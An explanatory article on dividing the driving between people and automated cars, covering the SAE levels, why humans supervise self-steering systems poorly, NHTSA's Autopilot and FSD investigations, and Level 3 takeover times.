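# Dividing the driving between people and automated cars: supervision, responsibility, explanation and the case for full automation

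## How driving is divided between the person and the car

In an automated car, computers use cameras, radar and other sensors to do some or, in a few cases, all of the driving. In most of the automated cars on sale in 2026, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects its mistakes. In a small number, the person may look away but must resume driving when the car signals. In a driverless taxi, nobody aboard has to drive. Manufacturers and policymakers distinguish these arrangements using a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued the scale in January 2014.

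Much of the dispute about automated cars concerns the person's share of the driving. If people are bad at supervising software, one remedy is to let the car do all of the driving. Another is to keep the person driving and have the car intervene only when a crash is imminent. Choosing between these remedies requires a clear understanding of what the person does at each level of automation, because the role changes considerably between levels.

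### The parts of the driving task

Driving involves decisions on different time scales. Strategic decisions are about whether to go, where, and by what route. Tactical decisions are about manoeuvres such as overtaking. Operational control is the second-by-second work of steering, braking and accelerating. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) calls the tactical and operational work together the "dynamic driving task" and divides it into six parts: steering; controlling speed; monitoring the surroundings (detecting and classifying objects and preparing a response); carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights and signals. The task excludes trip planning, which SAE International leaves to the traveller, although software in some driverless vehicles may also choose the route or the departure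 time.

Coping with failure is a separate job, which engineers call the fallback. It begins when something breaks or when the car is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. Somebody or something then has to take over the driving or bring the car to a stable stop. A system that can drive may not be able to do this. For example, it might handle a motorway traffic jam for an hour but have no reliable way of getting to the roadside.

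| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Coping with failure | Planning the trip | Where it works | Example, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Ordinary car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Car does one, person the other | Person | Person | Person | Set conditions | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 (driver assistance) | Car | Person | Person | Person | Set conditions | Tesla's Full Self-Driving |
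| 3 (conditional automation) | Car | Car | Person, usually after a request from the car | Person | Set conditions | Changan's Deepal pilot fleet in Chongqing |
| 4 (full automation within limits) | Car | Car | Car | Person or fleet operator, sometimes software | Set conditions | Driverless taxis |
| 5 (full automation everywhere) | Car | Car | Car | Person or fleet operator, sometimes software | Wherever a competent driver could drive | None |

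SAE International revised its J3016 standard with the International Organization for Standardization in 2021 but kept the six levels (Open Road Law Blog, *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity*, 2021). The official names differ slightly from common usage. SAE calls Level 1 "driver assistance" and reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5, but the argument about removing people from the driving concerns both Levels 4 and 5, because neither requires anyone to supervise or take over while the car drives.

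A car that can brake by itself in an emergency is still at Level 0, because SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count a system as driving automation if it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Adaptive cruise control does count, because it regulates speed continuously. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* points out.

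Level 3 cars are scarce. China's industry ministry approved two models in December 2025. According to TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025), the Changan model drives itself only within a single lane, in congested traffic, at up to 50 km/h. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system* describes the ministry's decision as approval for sale, but private buyers could not get one of the cars. Caixin Global's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self-Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025) reported a pilot fleet of 46 cars with certified professionals as operators. Other carmakers are preparing Level 3 systems. Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to be ready by 2027. BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Walford (2026), in *Autonomous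 Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors will put its "eyes-off" system first on an updated 2028 Cadillac.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a review by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues that draws on papers up to 2024, lists Level 4 robotaxi services being tested in Beijing, Wuhan, Dubai, San Francisco and Tokyo. The San Francisco cars drove only in certain parts of the city, a restriction of the kind that separates Level 4 from Level 5.

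### Why a higher level is not a better car

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers label kinds of arrangement and do not rank them by merit or sophistication.

BMW offered both Level 2 and Level 3 systems in its 7 Series. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, the Level 3 feature, which BMW offered from 2024 until withdrawing it in mid-2026, worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant steers without the driver's hands at up to 130 km/h. The Level 2 system therefore covered far more road at more than twice the speed, but only the Level 3 system allowed the driver to look away. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Level 2 Mercedes system that can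 drive through city streets from starting point to destination, provided that the driver supervises it throughout. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, a decades-old technology, qualify as Level 4.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car may operate at several levels in a single trip. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits ready to correct it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person expected to take over when necessary.

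This last feature is important to the argument about removing people. The levels record the job that the designer expects a person to do, but not whether people can do it. SAE International adds that the roles are technical and do not settle anyone's legal position.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels of driving automation. They found that the terms do not match what these groups understand by them, but concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* takes a plainer approach and sorts trips by when a person will have to drive. It separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from those on which you must do so "in order to reach your destination". This distinction accounts for most of the difference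 between Level 3 and Level 4.

### One motorway trip through roadworks

Every system below Level 5 has operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and times its maker designed it for. Engineers call these its "operational design domain", and they all have to hold at once. For the second Chinese Level 3 model, the Arcfox Alpha S, they include a single lane, a top speed of 80 km/h and designated sections of three Beijing expressways, which CarNewsChina's *China grants first conditional L3 self-driving permits to Changan's Deepal SL03* (2025) lists junction by junction. A level alone therefore doesn't fully describe a system, and SAE International asks for both the level and the operating conditions.

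Suppose a woman is driving 150 km by motorway. Two-thirds of the way there, roadworks close one lane, direct traffic across the old lane markings to follow temporary ones, and remove the hard shoulder.

At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches. At roadworks, she has to notice the signs, judge whether the software is following the temporary lines or the old ones, and steer if it has chosen wrongly. She cannot count on a warning, because a Level 2 system can recognise only some of the things that matter on the road and may not register the roadworks as a problem. Some Level 2 cars have a system for drivers who stop responding. EcoloAuto's *Le prochain EyeSight décidera seul quand dépasser la voiture devant* describes one that Subaru is developing. A camera watches the driver's face, and if she no longer reacts, the car displays a warning, brakes sharply twice,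 then slows with its hazard lights and horn on and heads for the hard shoulder. The system responds to the driver's condition, not to the roadworks, so a driver who faces forward while thinking of something else may never trigger it.

At Level 3, she has been reading. The system was not designed for roadworks, so as the car nears them it issues a takeover request, a signal for her to resume driving. The joint 2021 text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, available through iTeh Standards, requires the system to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In that time she must put down the book, work out what is happening and take the wheel. She then drives through the roadworks herself and may switch the system back on afterwards. Some faults trigger no request. If a tyre bursts or the suspension breaks, SAE International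 expects her to feel it and respond.

If she does not respond, the outcome depends on the car. Some Level 3 systems can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop when it cannot go on and nobody takes over. SAE International's definition allows for this but does not guarantee it. It says the manoeuvre might be unavailable on a road without a clear shoulder, for example, and roadworks tend to create such conditions. The car may then stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. A Chinese standard due to take effect on 1 July 2027 is stricter. Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma* reports that if the driver has not responded within 10 seconds, the car must automatically change lanes if necessary, pull over and stop without obstructing traffic. At 120 km/h a car covers about 330 metres in those 10 seconds.

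At Level 4 the person may be asleep. If the car's operating conditions include roadworks, it drives through them. If they do not, it may still ask the person to take over, but the person's safety does not depend on responding. Without a response, the car performs the minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, for instance by leaving the motorway lanes before the roadworks begin. The person is then delayed. This is the distinction Newly Possible draws, and it is why a takeover request matters much less at Level 4 than at Level 3. After some failures, however, even a Level 4 car may stop in its path of travel. SAE International calls the result a "minimal risk condition", which is not necessarily a safe one.

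### How engineers have decided what to give to machines

In these examples, the person does whatever the designers did not automate. Engineers have a more deliberate method called function allocation, in which they list everything the combined system has to do and then decide whether the person, the machine or both should do each task.

The best-known aid to that decision is a pair of lists that Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and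 the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces the lists. Engineers later nicknamed such lists "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Applied to a car, the lists produce a division of driving similar to Level 2 or Level 3, and each task seems to go to the right party. The machine holds the lane and a steady gap, since this work is routine and precise. Making sense of confusing cones and contradictory markings takes improvisation and judgement, so it is left to the person.

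The person now has a new job that is on neither list, which is to monitor the car and be ready to take over when it can no longer handle the driving. Merat and Louw describe this as a change from active controller to monitor and supervisor. They report that critics have faulted the lists since the 1960s for treating the division as fixed and for ignoring the setting in which people work. A slow handover may do little harm on a factory floor, where a worker can start and stop the task, but on a motorway the driver has limited time to take over. Removing one task from a driver also changes the tasks that remain. Someone who is steering has to look at the road to steer, but once the car steers, looking becomes a separate task that she has to remember to do.

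Merat and Louw add responsibility and authority to the question of who is better at what. Responsibility requires each party's duties to be clear at every stage. Authority covers what each party may do, including whether it may take a task from the other. They ask whether a properly functioning system should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it, and suggest that a person should perhaps have less authority to take over after a long period of automated driving. That suggestion is troubling for Level 3, where SAE International expects the system to give up the driving as soon as the person asks, and where the person may be taking over because of a fault the system has not detected.

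### The argument for taking the person out

These difficulties feed an argument for full automation that runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person and a car share the driving, the person is left to supervise the car or to rescue it.
2. People do both of these jobs badly.
3. Better automation makes them worse at it, because they have less reason to pay attention and less practice at driving.
4. It is then unfair to blame them when they fail.
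5. So the car should do all of the driving and the person none of it.

The first premise nearly restates the table, in which the driver's job is supervision at Level 2 and rescue at Level 3. A driver at Level 1 also supervises, but she still controls the steering or the speed, which gives her a reason to keep looking. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about human performance. Merat and Louw accept Premise 2 and list fading attention, drowsiness and loss of skill among the effects of long reliance on automation. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and a person might reject it while accepting the others, for instance by arguing that a driver who chose to switch the system on also accepted the job that came with it.

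Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they count against one way of dividing the work and there is more than one alternative to it. The rival conclusion is that the person should drive and the machine should back her up. She steers and watches the road, as drivers always have, and the software intervenes when she is about to leave her lane or hit something. This also spares her from supervising the machine, since the machine now monitors her driving. It arguably fits the Fitts lists better too, because a machine can wait indefinitely and then react fast. Such a car could be at Level 0 in SAE International's scheme, which is not a defect if the levels do not rank quality. But it would not help people who cannot drive, and drivers would still make ordinary mistakes until the machine caught them.

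One could also accept that premise 2 describes people today and try to change that. Merat and Louw reach this conclusion from much the same evidence. They want research on keeping drivers alert, followed by better training and clearer displays. If these measures worked well enough, premise 2 would no longer be true, and both the argument for full automation and its rival would fail.

Level 4 also provides only part of what the conclusion recommends. A Level 4 motorway feature makes the woman a passenger for most of her 150 km and a driver at both ends, so her skills may still decline even though she still needs them. A driverless taxi avoids this problem because she never drives it, but the company may have remote staff who help its cars out of trouble. If a system relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE International classifies it as Level 3, and someone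 still has to rescue it.

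## Why people supervise a self-steering car badly

The argument for full automation depends on two claims, that people supervise machines badly and that they get worse at it as the machines improve. Psychologists made both claims about factories and aircraft decades before carmakers sold cars that steer themselves. Researchers have since examined both claims on test tracks, in simulators and with cameras in volunteers' cars. The first has held up well. The second is harder to test on the road, and even if it is true, more reliable automation can still reduce crashes.

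### The operator with nothing to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to industrial plant operators when engineers automate their work. The engineers may see the operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them. But the operators keep whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

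Monitoring is limited by vigilance, the ability to keep attending to something when almost nothing happens. Citing Mackworth's work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm could do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked for a long time. One classic way to make them look was to have them write the readings in a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

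Taking over is also difficult because the operator's manual skills fade without use, and he may not know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act quickly has had no such preparation. He also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge saw a paradox in this, since automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control can do.

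The half-hour limit may be too pessimistic for driving, because it concerns displays on which very little happens, while the view through a windscreen keeps changing. Bainbridge's advice about taking over is harder to dismiss. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Many motorway hazards develop within a few seconds, and stopping in the lane is not a safe shutdown.

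### How attention fades over weeks of use

On her first trip in a Level 2 car, a driver has good reason to watch it closely because she does not know what it will do. The car holds its lane and she has nothing to correct. After the next trip goes the same way, she reasonably concludes that the system works. Glancing at her phone rarely causes a problem, so she does it more often and for longer. Eventually she fails to notice that the traffic ahead has slowed or that a van has moved up beside her. She has lost what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. If the car now makes a mistake, she has to regain that awareness before she can decide what to do.

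A driver's attention fades because her own experience misleads her about the system's safety, though the usual name for this, complacency, suggests a fault of character. Suppose that the system makes a dangerous mistake at random, once every 10,000 km on average. About 37% of drivers (1/e) will then meet no such mistake in their first 10,000 km, so nothing they have seen gives them a reason to believe that the system ever makes one.

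The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, recorded this change in volunteers driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. Once they had got used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, had a weaker effect.

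IIHS later repeated the analysis with three more groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the first two weeks with the second two, and manual driving with each kind of assistance. In the later weeks, drivers again had higher odds of being distracted or driving hands-free when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, but the groups differed. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, and this hardly changed over the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

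Slowly growing trust cannot explain the inattention of that last group, who were looking away from the start. The samples are also small, and because drivers choose when to switch the system on, they may have used it mostly on quiet roads where they would have paid less attention anyway. Still, the studies establish fairly well that people using Level 2 systems spend a lot of time doing other things.

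### More reliable automation, fewer rescues

In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley argues that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. She attributes it partly to lapses of vigilance and to trust, and partly to changes in the feedback people receive and to the difference between doing a task and passively following it. The claim draws on several decades of research on human oversight of automation, which she reviewed in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017).

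Whether this makes the car more dangerous is a separate matter, and it comes down to a multiplication. Harm becomes likely when the car makes a dangerous mistake and the person does not correct it in time:

uncaught failures per km = dangerous failures per km × share the person misses

The figures below are invented.

| Car | Dangerous failures | Share the person misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
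| A | One per 1,000 km | 1% | One per 100,000 km |
| B | One per 10,000 km | 10% | One per 100,000 km |
| C | One per 10,000 km | 30% | Three per 100,000 km |
| D | One per 1,000,000 km | 100% | One per 1,000,000 km |

Car A fails so often that its driver stays alert and catches 99 of every 100 failures. Car B fails a tenth as often, but its driver misses 10% of failures instead of 1%, so the two cars are equally safe. Car C is as reliable as Car B, but its driver misses 30%, which makes it three times as dangerous as Car A. Endsley's claim implies only that drivers miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. Safety gets worse only if that share rises faster than the failure rate falls, which her claim does not guarantee. If Car B's driver missed 5%, for example, she would be twice as safe as Car A's driver.

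The share of failures that the driver misses cannot exceed 100%. Nobody is watching in Car D, and it is still ten times as safe as Car A. The danger is therefore in a middle range, where the car is good enough that the driver stops watching but still needs her supervision. People who favour full automation can reasonably take this as a reason to skip the middle range, but it doesn't show that any particular car is past it. Removing the supervisor from Car B would raise its uncaught failures tenfold.

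Crash reports alone are not enough to fill in the third column for real cars, because a driver who corrects a mistake in time has no crash to report. The formula also leaves out mistakes that happen only because two parties share the driving, such as a driver switching off the steering without realising it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. An airline can send its pilots to a simulator every few months, but a carmaker can't easily ask its customers to do the same.

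### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

Getting drivers to look back at the road only partly solves the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested how far it helps, in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

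The researchers' reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to mismatched expectations and concluded that an engaged driver has to understand that she needs to act, as well as look at the threat.

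The 28% comes from staged surprises on a test track, so it does not estimate the rate on ordinary roads. Participants may have assumed that the researchers would not let them be harmed, and a garbage bag does not obviously call for hard braking. Whatever the exact percentage, the most important finding is that a driver can pass every outward test of attention and still not intervene.

A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports this. It compared manual drivers with people supervising a Level 2 system with their hands off the wheel. When a hazard developed, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard forced them to. The study also measured when drivers first looked at a pedestrian approaching from the left. The one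 significant difference between manual and automated driving was inconsistent with the other results, and the researchers thought it might be a fluke. At least part of the delay therefore seems to come after the driver has seen the hazard.

Some delay is probably unavoidable when a person supervises a car instead of driving it. A driver brakes as soon as she thinks she needs to. A supervisor who sees the same stopped lorry has good reason to wait, because the car has handled stopped lorries before and usually brakes by itself. She learns that it has failed only after the point when it would normally brake, which leaves her less time to brake herself. She could avoid this by always braking early, but then she would be driving the car herself. This is a version of Bainbridge's point that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly and can only judge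 whether its decisions look acceptable.

### What the US regulator found about Autopilot

The largest body of evidence from public roads comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US safety regulator. It investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within the lane. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the remaining 467 as follows:

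- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). An attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late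 or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

NHTSA said that many of these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The regulator had already said in June 2022 that drivers in most of the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's alerts (Carrier Management, 2022). Two years earlier, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents, had criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" after a fatal crash in 2018.

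NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier, because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off. The other systems tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. This difference may affect whether people are willing to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles with such systems. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The drivers were predicting their own behaviour, and people who buy different brands may differ in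 other ways too.

NHTSA was also concerned about the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist". IIHS researchers raised a similar point about names in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, which reports their survey of regular users of three Level 2 systems. They cautioned that age and sex might also explain some of the differences between owners, since Autopilot's users were mostly male and younger than Super Cruise's.

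NHTSA's investigation shows that Level 2 supervision fails repeatedly, in a recognisable way, when an attentive driver would have had several seconds to act. It doesn't show what share of the car's failures drivers miss, because it started from crashes, and a driver who noticed a parked fire engine and braked does not appear in its files. It also doesn't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving, because Tesla's remote data mostly capture crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

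NHTSA treated this as a safety defect, and Tesla stated that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings through a software update. By the end of 2025 it had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). There are reasons to doubt that the update worked, though they don't establish that it failed. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. By May it knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). In its own tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA could not identify a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

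### The open investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than Autopilot, including steering on city streets. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion about it, and the public information so far consists of crash reports, concerns and questions.

One investigation concerns poor visibility. The system relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures their view and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can demand a recall. The investigation now covers more than 3.2 million cars, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess, among other things, whether the system can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

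Early evidence suggests that in some crashes Tesla's FSD software did not warn drivers in time that its view was impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software failed to detect that ordinary conditions were impairing its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

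Failures of this kind are particularly hard for a supervisor to catch. A driver squinting into low sun may still see the road well enough and not realize that the cameras can't. Without a warning, she has no reason to become more alert, so she is no more likely to catch a failure even though the car is more likely to fail.

Tesla began work on an update to this detection software in June 2024. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said publicly that a newer technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or in which cars.

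In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and what research Tesla had done on the effect. It also asks which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on. It asks about several public statements, including one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA does not claim in the request that the yellow alert or Musk's reply caused any of the crashes.

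In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing into lanes against the direction of traffic. It initially covered 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA said the violations seemed to occur most often at intersections. A supervisor there may have very little time between realising that the car will not stop and entering the path of other traffic.

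Newer crash reports call for more caution than the completed Autopilot investigation. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three fatal crashes in which federal records listed one of the systems as engaged, though redactions limit what the public can learn from those records. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. In the 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according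 to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot fix

One reply is that supervision fails because cars monitor drivers so poorly, and that better monitoring would fix it. The two main forms of monitoring are a sensor in the steering column that detects the small twisting force of a hand on the wheel, and a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then sounds a warning, and may finally slow down or block her from using the system for a while.

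Monitoring does change behaviour. The reminders in Victor's experiments kept drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, and a driver who is looking ahead can at least see the hazard. A camera that reliably detects sleep would also address the kind of failure the Fairfield driver described. But Tesla's cars already monitor the driver, and if his account is accurate, this monitoring did not prevent the crash.

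Drivers can learn to satisfy the attention sensor without paying attention. IIHS studied 14 people who had never used a partial automation system and who drove more than 12,000 miles (about 19,000 km) with Autopilot, according to Electronics360. Many of them quickly learned the interval between reminders. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who are trained to think that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. Similarly, Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

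Checking that drivers have their hands on the wheel can itself cause problems. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of Autopilot and an earlier version of FSD. One driver admitted to forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, after which the car beeped and made the driver take over. Another found it hard to show the car that there were hands on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. This resembles the 111 crashes in which NHTSA thought that drivers had switched off the steering unintentionally.

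Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool with a nudge, but they measure where a driver is looking, not whether she expects the car to brake. Suppose the driver of Car B misses 10% of failures, half because she is looking elsewhere and half because she is looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to deal with it. A perfect camera system would eliminate the first half, reducing uncaught failures from one per 100,000 km to one per 200,000 km. A regulator could sensibly require cameras for that improvement, but they would not prevent the other half, and how large that share is on real roads is unknown.

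Bainbridge rejected the idea of having control-room machines make occasional deliberate mistakes, because operators would stop trusting them. A carmaker that used such mistakes to correct drivers' expectations might face the same problem. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the car only assists and needs "an active driver to lead and share control".

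## What happens when the car asks the person to take over

At Level 3, the driver does not have to supervise the car constantly, a task people do badly at Level 2, but she knows almost nothing about the traffic around her when the car asks her to take over. Experiments suggest that most people can get back to the controls within a few seconds. Understanding the scene and steering steadily take longer, and the slowest people take many times as long as the average.

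### From the signal to steady steering

Suppose that the woman on the motorway is reading as her Level 3 car nears the roadworks, this time at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second). The takeover goes through these steps, some of which overlap:

1. The car detects that it is about to reach a limit. A map may show the roadworks a kilometre ahead, or the car may notice them only when its cameras lose the lane markings.
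2. It issues the takeover request, using a sound, a message on a display, a vibration or some combination of these.
3. She looks up from her book at the road.
4. She puts the book down, finds the wheel and the pedals, and perhaps moves her seat forward.
5. She works out what is happening, including which lane is closing and whether anyone is beside her.
6. She decides whether to brake, change lanes or carry on.
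7. She brakes or steers.
8. Her steering settles down over the next half minute or so.

Researchers most often time the interval from step 2 to step 7, though they sometimes time the driver's first glance or the moment her hands reach the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as running from the request, or from the event on the road that calls for a response, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The car's sensors can record that action precisely, but they can't record when she understands the situation, which may be later. Someone startled by an alarm may well grab the wheel before looking properly at the road.

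Touching the wheel too early can leave the person worse off than doing nothing. The car keeps driving until she takes over, and it should hand over control as soon as she asks. If she takes the wheel after two seconds but understands the scene only after six, she drives for four seconds, or about 144 metres at 130 km/h, without understanding what is ahead.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) makes a similar distinction, counting a takeover as finished only when the driver has dealt with the situation that prompted the request and is driving normally again. It cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over by the usual measure, but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

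### The average takeover and the slow ones

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 97 metres in 2.7 seconds.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, too wide a range to reflect reaction time alone. In one of the fastest experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it on average. Within studies that compared short and long time budgets, drivers with the longer budget took 1.35 seconds more. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. Drivers with time to spare check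 their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over.

A slow takeover may therefore be a good one, and a very fast one may mean that the driver was already in trouble. Zhang and colleagues concluded that engineers should preferably give drivers enough time, for instance by using longer-range sensors, and need not aim for short takeover times.

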